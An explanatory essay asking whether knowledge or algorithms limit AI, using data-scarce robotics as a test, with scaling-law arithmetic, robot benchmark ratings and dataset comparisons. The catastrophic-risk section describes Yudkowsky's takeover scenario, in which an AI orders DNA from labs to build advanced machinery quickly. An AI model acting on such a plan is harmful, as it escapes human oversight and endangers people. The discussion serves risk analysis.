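# Robotics and other data-scarce domains as tests of whether knowledge limits AI capability

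## What would it mean for knowledge, and not algorithms, to limit AI?

Current artificial intelligence (AI) systems do best at work that people have recorded in bulk, such as prose, software and mathematics. They do worse in data-scarce domains, where a model has few recorded examples to learn from. These include handling physical objects, writing in languages with little digital text, and running laboratory experiments. Robotics is the usual example, because the internet holds trillions of written words but far fewer recordings of robots' movements.

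If knowledge limits AI, a system's general ability depends mainly on how much it has learned about the world, and it will be weak wherever it has had little to learn from. If algorithms are the limit, present learning methods are wasteful, and a better method could learn enough from the few examples that exist. Which of these is true affects what to expect of the next generation of robots and how suddenly powerful AI might arrive.

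### The basic terms of machine learning

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a network by running examples through it, measuring the error in its output, and changing the weights slightly to reduce that error.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of this process, and usually uses text and images that nobody gathered for a particular task. A language model might receive the words "the kettle is on the" and assign a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that "stove" becomes likelier. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because these all help it predict text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital could fine-tune a pretrained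 model on ten thousand discharge letters so that it writes letters in the hospital's format.

Transfer is improvement in one domain that comes from training in another. A model already trained on a lot of Spanish needs less Portuguese text to write decent Portuguese than a model that starts from nothing. Sample efficiency measures how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one program can sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones after 50 photographs and another needs 5,000 to do it equally well, the first is a hundred times as sample-efficient at that task.

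A scaling law is an observed relationship between a model's error and the amount of data, computation or weights used to build the model. A common form is L = E + A / D^α, where L is the error, D is the number of training examples, E is the error that no amount of data removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. If α is 0.1, ten times as much data cuts the removable part of the error by about a fifth, because 10^(−0.1) is about 0.79. Each halving takes about a thousand times as much data, so progress can continue for a long time but needs ever larger increases in data.

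### Data, knowledge and algorithm

According to the formula, one can reduce the error by collecting more examples, which raises D, or by finding a learner with a smaller A or a larger α, which gets more out of each example. Data here are the recorded examples, knowledge is what a learner extracts from them, and the algorithm is the procedure that extracts the knowledge and uses it. For example, a thousand videos of people pouring water are data, and the expectation that a full glass will spill at a slight tilt is knowledge. The algorithm includes the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its weights and any planning method it uses afterwards.

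In practice, knowledge, algorithms and computing power are hard to separate. The amount of data is a poor measure of knowledge, since a million recordings of the same drawer opening contain little more knowledge than a hundred do. Knowledge also makes further learning faster. A pretrained network may need far fewer robot recordings than an untrained one, which on a graph looks exactly like a better algorithm even though the learning rule is the same. Some knowledge is itself an algorithm. A child who learns long division from examples has acquired one, and a language model may similarly acquire methods of reasoning from text. More computing power can also let the same algorithm learn more from the same data.

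The knowledge hypothesis is the view that general capability is limited mainly by how much a system has learned about the world. The algorithm hypothesis is the view that it is limited mainly by how well a system learns and reasons, so that a better learner would need little data from each domain. Both views are compatible with the fact that a learner needs some data and that data does nothing without a learner. The disagreement is over whether more knowledge or better algorithms would increase capability more.

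### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the dispute over content

The dispute goes back to at least late 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world, an event they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate, and a summary by Kaj Sotala.

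Hanson divided a mind into content (its many small, modular features) and architecture (the few features that are most important and least modular). He thought most of a mind's abilities came from content. In December 2008 he wrote that humanity's inheritance from the past is mostly "steadily accumulating modular 'content' within our architectures". He compared minds to cities. A planner could design a better New York, with the roads and subways in the right places, but hardly anyone would move there, because most of New York's value comes from what has accumulated inside it. In 2011 he predicted that the abilities of future superintelligences "will come mainly from vast mental content and computational resources".

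In his December 2008 reply, Yudkowsky came close to defining the algorithm hypothesis when he wrote that intelligence was "about being able to learn lots of things, not about knowing lots of things". He thought a well-designed mind would do more than a human does, using less sensory data. He added that such a mind "does not use zero data", and he expected a small group of programmer-teachers, and later a huge pool of electronic data, to be enough.

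Yudkowsky and Hanson both appealed to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky took it as evidence for the importance of architecture, since the two species have mostly the same brain areas and a modest set of changes had enormous effects. Hanson answered that the human advantage was culture, which let people save knowledge that had previously died with its owner. The comparison does not settle much, because some change in the brain must have made culture possible, but a human raised without any culture would not build a computer.

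Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the importance of knowledge than their slogans suggest. When Hanson restated the foom scenario in 2011, he described an AI that starts out knowing almost nothing and after a few weeks knows more than everyone else put together. Knowledge is essential in that scenario too, and the two men disagree about how fast a good enough learner could get it. They also used terms somewhat differently from the definitions above. Hanson counted routines and strategies as content, and he treated computing power as another source of ability. Yudkowsky was willing to describe architecture as a kind of "knowledge", such as knowing to look for causal structure.

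Later events partly supported each side. Hanson had defended Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered facts about the world into a database by hand, on the theory that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Cyc never became a powerful AI. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay from the period of GPT-4 (a language model that OpenAI released in 2023), counts this as a clear point for Yudkowsky. But Cyc's failure is evidence against typing in knowledge as logical statements, and less clearly evidence against the need for knowledge.

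In 2017 Google's DeepMind laboratory presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without any human games and reached superhuman strength after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, since the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports Hanson's reply that his view had always allowed for narrow tools to progress quickly without content.

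Go is also an unusually favourable case. Its rules fit on a page and a computer can apply them without error, so AlphaGo Zero could produce as many correctly scored games as it needed without any human games. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and said that a defender of content might fall back on the claim that the real environment contains "lots of empirical bits" that even a very fast thinker would find hard to learn. He doubted this, and proposed writing the assumption down and looking out for evidence against it. Robotics and laboratory science are good places to look, because a learner there cannot work out friction, breakage or the behaviour of a cell from a short list of rules.

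Language models favoured Hanson more. Their makers trained them on a large share of everything people have written, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that Google's PaLM 2 paper credited 18 people for work on data, more than for architecture. The essay still does not settle which man was right about content. That seems correct, because a current method's dependence on human text is evidence about that method, while the algorithm hypothesis is partly about learners nobody has built yet. This also makes the algorithm hypothesis harder to refute than its rival.

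The essay concludes more firmly that Hanson's emphasis on computing power held up and that Yudkowsky's expectation of progress mainly through algorithms did not. It also notes that AI research has largely converged on one type of network, the transformer, for text, images and speech. This slightly supports the knowledge hypothesis, because if much the same algorithm does well in one domain and badly in another, the difference may lie in the data it had to learn from. But transformers may also suit text better than motion.

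### Why the answer bears on catastrophic risk

Hanson and Yudkowsky cared about content and architecture because they would affect how quickly and visibly AI progressed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected gradual change, like the agricultural or industrial revolution, with each invention serving as a starting point for others. If an AI has to acquire its abilities domain by domain, somebody has to collect the recordings, run the experiments and put the robots to work, and outsiders can watch them do it. Governments and companies would have time to notice a dangerous ability and respond.

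A compact general method would remove much of that warning. Yudkowsky argued that human-level work in biological research, for example, would need a mind general enough to do many other things, so the abilities would tend to arrive together. In a 2013 paper included in his book with Hanson, Yudkowsky described the possible outcomes using a number from nuclear physics, k, which is roughly how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. If k is below one, improvement fizzles out. If k is slightly above one, improvement resembles ordinary economic growth, and if k is far above one, it is explosive.

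The nuclear comparison also shows why the length of each cycle matters. In the first man-made chain reaction, at Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicists to control it. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons were released late. Without them, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The need for physical data could slow AI in a similar way. If each round of improvement has to wait for new experiments or new hours of robot operation, the whole process can go no faster than they do, however fast the AI system computes.

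Yudkowsky's example of an intelligence explosion assumes that a lack of knowledge would not hold the AI back. The AI solves protein structure prediction, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and uses the resulting molecules to build more advanced machinery, all within a short time. If knowledge does limit AI, the plan would probably stall at the laboratory, where the molecules would fail in ways that nobody had recorded.

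The knowledge hypothesis is not reassuring in itself. Hanson expected growth that was gradual only by comparison, with the world economy doubling in between a month and a year. Records of software and human persuasion are plentiful, so an AI that could not load a dishwasher might still do great damage through computers and people. Slow progress also helps only if somebody notices it. When Hanson remarked that a two-year foom might give the world a year in which to destroy the AI, Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

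### Four predictions

The 2008 debate relied mostly on analogies. Data-scarce domains allow something closer to a test, because researchers can in principle change the data and the general model separately. The knowledge hypothesis yields four predictions.

1. With the general model held fixed, ability tracks the amount of domain data. A laboratory could fine-tune copies of one model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations (recordings of a task being done) and compare the results. The algorithm hypothesis also allows for a rising curve, since a wasteful learner needs many examples. But it implies that better learners should reach the same level far sooner, and that with a good one the curve should flatten early because little is left to learn. A rising curve from a single model therefore proves less than it seems to.

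2. With domain data held fixed, a better general model helps little. Here the algorithm hypothesis predicts the opposite: put a stronger reasoner behind the same robot arm and performance should jump. The difficulty is that stronger general models have usually also trained on more text and images. A jump would count against the strict view that each domain needs its own data, and leave open the looser view that broad knowledge of the world is what matters. The clean comparison changes the learning method and keeps all the training data the same.

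3. New domain data closes the gap. If robots lag because recordings are missing, then supplying the recordings should bring them level with no new learning method. On the algorithm hypothesis the gap should shrink slowly or stay open until someone finds a better method, and should then close with little new data. A fair test has to keep the hardware the same, as a project that pays for a million demonstrations may well buy better hands and cameras too.

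4. Synthetic data helps only as far as it carries information from outside the model. Synthetic data are training examples that a model or simulator produces. The algorithm hypothesis predicts larger gains, because a good reasoner can work out the consequences of what it already has, much as a student improves by solving problems without opening a new textbook.

Information theory supports part of the fourth prediction. Let W be the facts about the world, M the model, and S the examples that the model generates with no other input. Then I(W; S) ≤ I(W; M), which means the examples cannot contain more information about the world than the model does. If the model has no information about how slippery wet glass is, its examples will have none either. Checking the examples against reality removes this limit, even if the check returns only a pass or a fail, because the result adds information.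 AlphaGo Zero had such a check because the rules of Go determined who had won each game.

However, the inequality does not limit skill. The rules of arithmetic imply everything in a multiplication table, but learning the table is still useful. So the knowledge hypothesis is consistent with a model improving through practice on its own mathematical reasoning. It would be evidence against the hypothesis if a model discovered the friction of an unfamiliar material in the same way.

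### Why success through transfer is ambiguous

Suppose a language model with no robot training guides a mechanical arm to a mug and lifts it by the handle. One interpretation is that general reasoning has carried over to a new field, as the algorithm hypothesis predicts. Another is that the model's pretraining text already contained the relevant knowledge in another form, since it probably included physics textbooks, robot manuals, control software and complaints about grippers that drop things. In that case, picking up mugs was never as data-scarce as the shortage of robot recordings implied. The two interpretations are even harder to tell apart when developers do not publish their training data, because outsiders cannot rule out that it included robot recordings.

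Defenders of the knowledge hypothesis can abuse this ambiguity by attributing every success to some text the model might have seen, so that no result could count against them. They need to specify in advance what information is missing. No text records how far one particular worn gripper slips, how heavy an unlabelled box is, or how a newly invented latch opens. Experimenters can also simulate a world with the wrong friction or gravity, where knowledge from books is misleading, and count how many attempts the model needs to adjust. If it adjusts within a few attempts, its success is at least partly due to how well it learns. If it fails until someone supplies thousands of examples, the knowledge hypothesis better explains the result on that task, though a more efficient learner might have needed fewer.

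## How far behind are robots, in ability and in data?

All four predictions assume that robots lag, but it is hard to measure by how much because robot researchers use many different benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring rules). Nearly every good system scores close to 100% on older benchmarks, while most score in single digits on newer ones, and two systems may never have attempted the same task.

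### Robot ability on a chess scale

Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, got round the problem with a method that examiners use to compare school tests of different difficulty. They took 44 robot policies (models or programs that turn what a robot senses into what it does next), released between December 2022 and October 2026, and gathered 395,092 trials on four benchmarks: LIBERO, SimplerEnv, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo. They then fitted Elo ratings, as in chess, except that a policy's opponent is a task. The model is

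P / (1 − P) = 10^((μ + γ − β) / 400)

where P is the expected score, μ is the policy's general capability, β is the task's difficulty, and γ allows for a policy that does unusually well or badly on one benchmark. A policy rated 400 points above a task has odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of 91%.

Of the 44 policies, 25 were tested on more than one benchmark, and their results make it possible to put the benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose a policy equally suited to two benchmarks succeeds nine times in ten on a typical task from one and once in ten on a typical task from the other. Its odds of success differ by a factor of 81, which puts the harder task about 760 points above the easier one. Policies tested on only one of the two benchmarks can then be placed on the same scale. To check the method, Yang and colleagues hid each of the 25 policies' results on one benchmark and predicted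 them from its other results. The predicted mean scores were off by 6.8 percentage points on average, compared with 11.9 for assuming that the policy would do as well as the other policies had.

The highest-rated policy, X Square Robot's WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, is about 18 times as capable as RT-1, a Google policy from December 2022, meaning that its odds of success are about 18 times as high. On tasks where RT-1 succeeds 50% of the time, the newer policy should succeed about 95% of the time, and where RT-1 succeeds 1% of the time, the newer policy should succeed about 15% of the time. Capability doubled every 8.5 months on average. The top rating has risen by about 730 points a year since June 2026, compared with 70 before. Raw scores jumped too. The best mean score on RoboTwin 2.0's randomized scenes stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026.

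Robots are still unreliable on the harder tests. On RoboDojo, the hardest of the four, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite averages 42%. Anthropic reports 65% for its general-purpose language model Claude Fable 5.2, but Yang and colleagues could not rate that model without task-by-task results. Randomizing the scene in RoboTwin 2.0 typically cuts an expected score of 50% to 8%.

All four benchmarks are simulations, so the ratings do not show how well a policy works on a real robot. The link between the one-armed benchmarks (LIBERO and SimplerEnv) and the two-armed ones is also weak. The 18-fold figure depends on that link, because RT-1 ran only SimplerEnv and WALL-OSS-1.0-lite ran only RoboDojo. RT-1's rating may be too high, since it outranks π0, which the company Physical Intelligence released almost two years later. The tenfold speed-up is based on eight records in four months. Tuning a policy for one test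 can also make it look much better than it is. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97% of LIBERO trials but almost never on RoboDojo.

The ratings alone also can't show how much of the faster progress came from data and how much from algorithms, because both improved together. Larger datasets appeared in 2026, but so did many world-action models, which are policies that predict how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move. Six of the eight best policies are of this type.

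Real robots can do well in narrower settings. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* in November 2026 that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, as a proof of concept. The robotics company Generalist reported in April 2026 that its GEN-1 model averaged 99% on jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones, though it fell short on some other tasks. The difference matters on a production line, where a robot handling one part a minute would fail on average every 25 minutes at 96% success and every 100 minutes at 99%.

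### Goldberg's 100,000 years

The most quoted figure for the shortage of robot data comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Ambi Robotics. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, which handles both pictures and words. Robots need video paired with motor commands, and the largest such dataset contained about one year of data. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

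Goldberg mentions "commonly-accepted metrics" without listing them, but ordinary figures reproduce his result. The largest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*. Take 20 trillion, and use the rates that Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes, which are 1.3 tokens per word and 300 words a minute:

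20 trillion tokens ÷ 1.3 ≈ 15.4 trillion words

15.4 trillion words ÷ 300 ≈ 51 billion minutes ≈ 97,500 years

The 100,000-year figure is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The calculation assumes someone who reads around the clock. At eight hours a day, the reading would take almost 300,000 years. The calculation also leaves out images, which Goldberg's editorial counts, although in an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) he describes the same 100,000 years as text alone.

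The one year of robot data is close to the 10,000 hours used to train π0, since a year has 8,766 hours. In *PRIME-1*, Satish, Mahler and Goldberg list that dataset alongside 4,000 hours from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection, and 200,000 hours, or almost 23 years, from Ambi's package-sorting machines. So the "one year" describes recordings of people operating robots through varied tasks, and leaves out the far longer but narrower record held by Ambi, Goldberg's own company.

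### Is a year a sensible unit?

Goldberg's comparison relies on reading time, which is a poor measure of information. It treats a second of robot recording as equal to the text a person reads in a second, about 6.5 tokens. A camera captures far more than that, but most of it repeats the previous frame. The roboticist Chris Paxton makes a similar guess in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, allowing one useful token per frame and ten frames a second. At that rate, a robot would have to record nonstop for about 6,300 years to match the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, a 2023 language model. Paxton then allows for idle time and rounds up, which gives 70,000 robot-years.

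He also says that each image takes up hundreds of tokens, most of which he assumes are useless. Nobody knows how many are useful, but if 100 per frame were, the 6,300 years would shrink to 63.

Paxton is much more optimistic than Goldberg about closing the gap. He divides his 70,000 years by 1,000 for robots working at once, by ten for simulated data and by ten again for video of people, which leaves about 0.7 years at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars. But this calculation works only if simulation and video supply different things and neither leaves out the hard part. Paxton concedes that the hard part may be the contact between a gripper and its surroundings, in which case robots would need far more data of their own.

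Web text is repetitive too. The same recipes, news stories and legal notices appear on thousands of pages, so 100,000 years of reading contains far fewer years of distinct material. For video, years are an even worse measure of useful data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, equal to a third of the data gap he describes, but he considers it unreliable for training robots because software cannot recover precise finger movements from flat pictures.

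Robots also may not need as much data as chatbots. A robot that clears tables doesn't have to deal with tax law or organic chemistry, as a chatbot does, and many robot policies start from a pretrained vision-language model that already recognizes a plate. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each of its headline tasks. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a successor that can learn a simple task from a single example, and tbreak puts its average success rate across ten such tasks at 59%. This efficiency came after very large amounts of pretraining on physical activity, so it is clearer that robots need less data per task than that they need less in total. Goldberg expects robots to need much more data than chatbots because he thinks physical skill is more complex than language. His comparison also assumes that robots will learn about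 as inefficiently as language models do, which someone who holds the algorithm hypothesis would dispute.

### Larger collections, and what they record

The datasets have grown enormously since Goldberg wrote, mainly because companies found ways to record physical work without a robot.

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer logs the cameras and the position of every joint. This gives the most complete data, recorded directly from the robot, but it requires a robot and a trained operator, and eight hours of work yields at most eight hours of data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report on a robot policy from the Chinese electronics company, adds that teleoperated recordings tend to repeat a narrow range of tasks and places. According to Generalist, operators move slowly because they cannot feel what the robot touches and see it poorly. But the equipment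 has become cheaper; *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, another essay by Paxton, says a four-armed Mobile ALOHA kit costs a little over $30,000, about what one research arm used to cost.

People can collect training data without a robot by doing tasks with a handheld, camera-equipped gripper like the one on the robot's arm. The recording captures the gripper's path but nothing about the arm that will later hold it. Xiaomi gathered more than 100,000 hours this way in homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoors. Labelling that much by hand was impractical, so Xiaomi used a vision-language model to describe the clips, which took about two weeks. It then trained the policy on about 10,000 more hours, mostly robot data, to connect the gripper movements to actual robots and ordinary instructions.

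First-person video is simpler still, since a worker only has to wear a camera. Paxton (2026), in *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*, argues that such video is cheap, varied and faithful to real physics, and notes that the company Lightwheel has released 100,000 hours of it. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reports that a start-up whose customers include three frontier AI laboratories now pays gig workers to film physical jobs. An industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) estimated that filming costs about 100 yuan an hour, while preparing the footage for training costs 500 to 700. At those prices, filming and preparing 100,000 hours would cost 60 to 80 million yuan.

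Video of human hands does not record how hard they squeeze. It also lacks the joint forces and motor limits of any particular robot (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). NVIDIA's Human-1M collection adds continuous head and hand tracking, which makes it easier to convert human movements into robot movements but does not supply the missing forces.

| Collection | Hours | Years of nonstop recording | What it records |
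|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, π0 | 10,000 | 1.1 | Mainly teleoperated robots |
| Xiaomi, own robot data | 7,200 | 0.8 | Mobile and two-armed robots |
| Ambi Robotics | 200,000 | 23 | Package-sorting robots at work |
| Xiaomi, pretraining data | 100,000 | 11.4 | People using handheld grippers |
| Lightwheel | 100,000 | 11.4 | First-person video |
| Generalist | 500,000 | 57 | People wearing recording devices |
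| NVIDIA Human-1M | 1,000,000 (100,000 public) | 114 | First-person video with head and hand tracking |

If NVIDIA's million hours count, the data gap has shrunk from about 100,000:1 to about 900:1 in little more than a year. Under Goldberg's stricter definition, which requires motor commands, the gap has changed much less, and Xiaomi's own robot recordings total less than a year.

More hours of data also do not guarantee a better robot. Xiaomi's policy ranks ninth in Yang and colleagues' ratings, while InternW0-Δ, a world-action model released two months later and trained on a little over 20,000 hours of open data, ranks fifth. The two differ in design as well as data, but the ranking is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the knowledge hypothesis that treats hours of recording as a measure of knowledge.

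### Will data solve robotics?

Roboticists disagree about whether filling the data gap is the right goal. At a large robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six of them debated whether data would solve robotics, with Goldberg as moderator. *Science Robotics* published the arguments that August in *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025).

In MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for a data-driven approach. Rus said that clean physical models stop working outside controlled settings, and that no one can write down first principles for folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began recovering from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to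 program. This improvement is better evidence than an analogy with chatbots, but it comes from a few tasks in one research programme.

Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned of "systems that work, until they suddenly don't", which is a serious worry when a robot is near people. Billard said that real-world data is scarce and physical tasks vary endlessly, so collecting more recordings could produce brittle machines. Park argued that we already know a lot about force and motion from physics, and a robot should not have to rediscover it from examples. Animesh Garg wanted both models and data, and reported that robots trained only on raw data had struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could predict.

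This differs slightly from the dispute between the knowledge and algorithm hypotheses, because the equations for finding which joint angles will put a robot's hand on a cup are also knowledge. Engineers wrote them down, so the robot did not have to learn them. Cyc took a similar approach to common sense, which, unlike the geometry of an arm, does not fit into a few equations.

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually win. In the meantime, he wants companies to combine learned models with "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning separate modules for jobs such as motion planning that engineers can test and repair individually. A robot built this way can be reliable enough to sell before anyone has 100,000 years of data, and it then records more data as it works. As examples, he cites Waymo's robot taxis and Ambi's machines, which have sorted over 100 million packages.

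But a robot that sorts packages mostly learns about packages. When Satish and colleagues pretrained Ambi's model on public images from outside its warehouses, its error in judging depth was 23% higher than with Ambi's own images. That supports collecting data on the job, but it also suggests that data from one job may be less useful in another. Goldberg expects skills to transfer to similar tasks, and Ambi has moved from sorting packages to stacking them, though kitchen work is much less similar to sorting.

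## How much better do robot models get as their data grows?

Goldberg recommends having robots record data as they work, which is worthwhile only if robot policies keep improving as their data grows. In 2026 several laboratories measured this by training copies of one model on different amounts of data and counting how often a robot succeeded with each copy.

### How a robot model turns images into movements

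Most of these models are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Engineers build them by taking a pretrained vision-language model and attaching a smaller network, the action expert, which produces movements. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, LingBot-VLA. LingBot-VLA receives pictures from three cameras, a written instruction such as "stack the bowls", and the current state of the robot's joints. The vision-language model processes the pictures and the instruction, and the action expert uses the result to produce the next 50 movements at once. The robot carries them out, and the cycle repeats with new pictures.

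A VLA learns by imitation. Each demonstration pairs what the cameras recorded with what the human operator did next, and training adjusts the weights until the model's movements resemble the operator's. Predicting the average movement would be a mistake, because people do the same task in different ways. If half the operators reach around the left of a bottle and half around the right, the average goes straight into the bottle. Many VLAs avoid this with flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random noise into one plausible sequence of movements. Training minimizes

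L = E ‖v(Aₛ, O, s) − (A − ε)‖², where Aₛ = sA + (1 − s)ε

O is everything the model observes, A is the demonstrated sequence of movements, and ε is random noise of the same size. The number s, chosen at random between 0 and 1, sets how much of the demonstration goes into the blend Aₛ. The network outputs v, its estimate of the direction from the noise to the demonstration, and A − ε is the true direction. The double bars with the small 2 give the squared error, and E averages it over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of s.

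Suppose the operator turned one joint by 10 degrees, the noise is 2 and s is 0.5. The blend is 6 and the true direction is 8, so a network that outputs 7 has a squared error of 1. When the robot is working there is no demonstration, so the model starts from pure noise and moves in small steps in the direction the network gives. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* uses five steps of 0.2. If the network gives a direction of 8 each time, the joint's value goes from 2 to 10.

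World-action models differ mainly in their starting point, which is usually a model trained on video, according to NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*.

The loss doesn't measure whether the robot completed the task. A model can score well by copying an operator's hesitations, so laboratories also have to test it on a robot. The scaling experiments below mostly vary the pretraining data, then fine-tune each model on the same demonstrations.

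### What more hours of data achieve

Wu and colleagues pretrained LingBot-VLA on between 3,000 and 20,000 hours of teleoperated recordings from nine types of two-armed robot. Success on 25 test tasks rose across that range, with no sign of levelling off. But on the full set of 100 tasks, the best version succeeded in only about 17% of trials after fine-tuning on 130 demonstrations of each task, compared with 13% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

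One of their comparisons seems to show how data affects a single model. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 14% of trials on the Galaxea R1Pro robot, but in only 3% to 6% on three other robots. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the large amount of R1Pro data in the model's pretraining. However, LingBot-VLA and another rival model also did best on the R1Pro, so that robot may simply be easier to control.

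Xiaomi tested its policy in rooms and with objects absent from the training data. Without pretraining on movements, the five-billion-parameter version succeeded 26% of the time. Pretraining on 2,500 hours of handheld-gripper recordings raised this to 53%, and 20,000 hours raised it to 75%. The success rate for putting away shoes rose from zero to 75%.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* also compares versions with about 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion weights, which succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of robot trials. It calls data volume the "primary bottleneck" because adding data reduced the error in predicted movements more than enlarging the model did. The robot trials support this less strongly, since doubling the data raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points on average (22 points over three doublings), while doubling the model's size raised it by 9 (18 points over two). The larger versions also start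 from larger vision-language models, so they differ in more than the number of weights.

The most carefully controlled experiment comes from *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (Zhao, Sheng and colleagues, November 2026), which trained copies of a world-action model called E2EWAM on 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,000 hours of robot data. Each set contained all the smaller ones and kept the same mix of tasks, and every copy had the same design and amount of computation. The team then fine-tuned each copy on five real-robot tasks, including folding clothes, moving a USB plug between ports and making iced tea. In unfamiliar conditions, such as new objects or backgrounds, average success rose from 8.00% to 37.34%.

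### The cost of a log-linear law

Zhao and colleagues found that success rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the hours. Using the two end points, the gain for each doubling of data is

(37.34 − 8.00) ÷ log₂(3,000 ÷ 200) ≈ 29.34 ÷ 3.91 ≈ 7.5 percentage points

Reaching 50% would take another 12.66 points, or about 1.7 doublings of the data, for a total of roughly 9,700 hours. By the same method, 75% would take about 97,000 hours and 90% about 390,000. Each 25-point gain requires about ten times as much total data.

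The straight line has to bend eventually, because success cannot exceed 100%. If each doubling of the data instead multiplied the odds of success by a constant, about 1.64 here, the policy would reach 90% sooner, at about 140,000 hours, but would need about 4 million hours to reach 99%. Measurements that stop at 37% cannot show which version is right, and the difference matters a lot for building a reliable robot.

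Similar laws for prediction error have the same problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UniWAM*, trained a model that combines language, video prediction and movement, and fitted its error as

L ≈ 0.03205 − 0.00302 ln D

where D is the number of hours of robot and human data. This formula reaches zero at about 41,000 hours, only four times as much as they used. No model will predict people's movements perfectly, so the curve must flatten before then, as the power law L = E + A / D^α does. When researchers report no saturation, they mean only that they have not reached the flat part.

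### When video of people helps a robot

Video of people is much easier to collect than robot data, but human hands look and move differently from grippers. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, pretrained a VLA on first-person video, using software to estimate wrist and finger positions in each frame. They fine-tuned it for a robotic hand that can move in 22 independent ways, with at most 100 robot demonstrations per task. The five tasks included separating one card from a deck and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. A version that learned only from wrist movements, not finger movements, did badly on all the tasks.

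Zheng and colleagues also found that a small amount of robot data made the human video much more useful. They recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks, with cameras in matching positions. After training on both the large human video collection and this smaller set, the model could learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, with 88% success. Its success rate at unscrewing bottles was 55%. Models missing one of the two collections failed.

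Chen and colleagues found that human video can also hurt performance. They trained UniWAM on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with and without a similar amount of human video, and tested it on simulated two-armed tasks in randomized scenes. With less than 1,000 hours of robot data, adding human video reduced success. From 1,000 hours it helped, and it helped more as the dataset grew. In a separate comparison at full scale, it raised success in randomized scenes from 63% to 68%. They argue that a small dataset emphasizes the differences between hands and grippers, while a large one lets the model learn the physics they share. Part of the gain with larger datasets may come from having twice as much data.

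The company Dyna Robotics (2026) ran the largest experiment. In August it announced that it had trained a world-action model, DYNA-2, on more than a million hours of human video, and claimed that performance improved smoothly with every added hour. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, an independent newsletter article, reports less smooth results. Across 14 tasks, after some fine-tuning on robot data, the overall score was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. The score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at zero up to 100,000 hours, then reached 90% at a million. The average can therefore rise steadily even when one skill appears suddenly, and nobody could have predicted from the earlier key-turning scores that more data would help.

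| Experiment | Data that increased | Hours | Score | Average gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Handheld-gripper recordings | 2,500 to 20,000 | 53% to 75% | 24 points |
| Zhao and colleagues | Robot recordings | 200 to 3,000 | 8% to 37% | 25 points |
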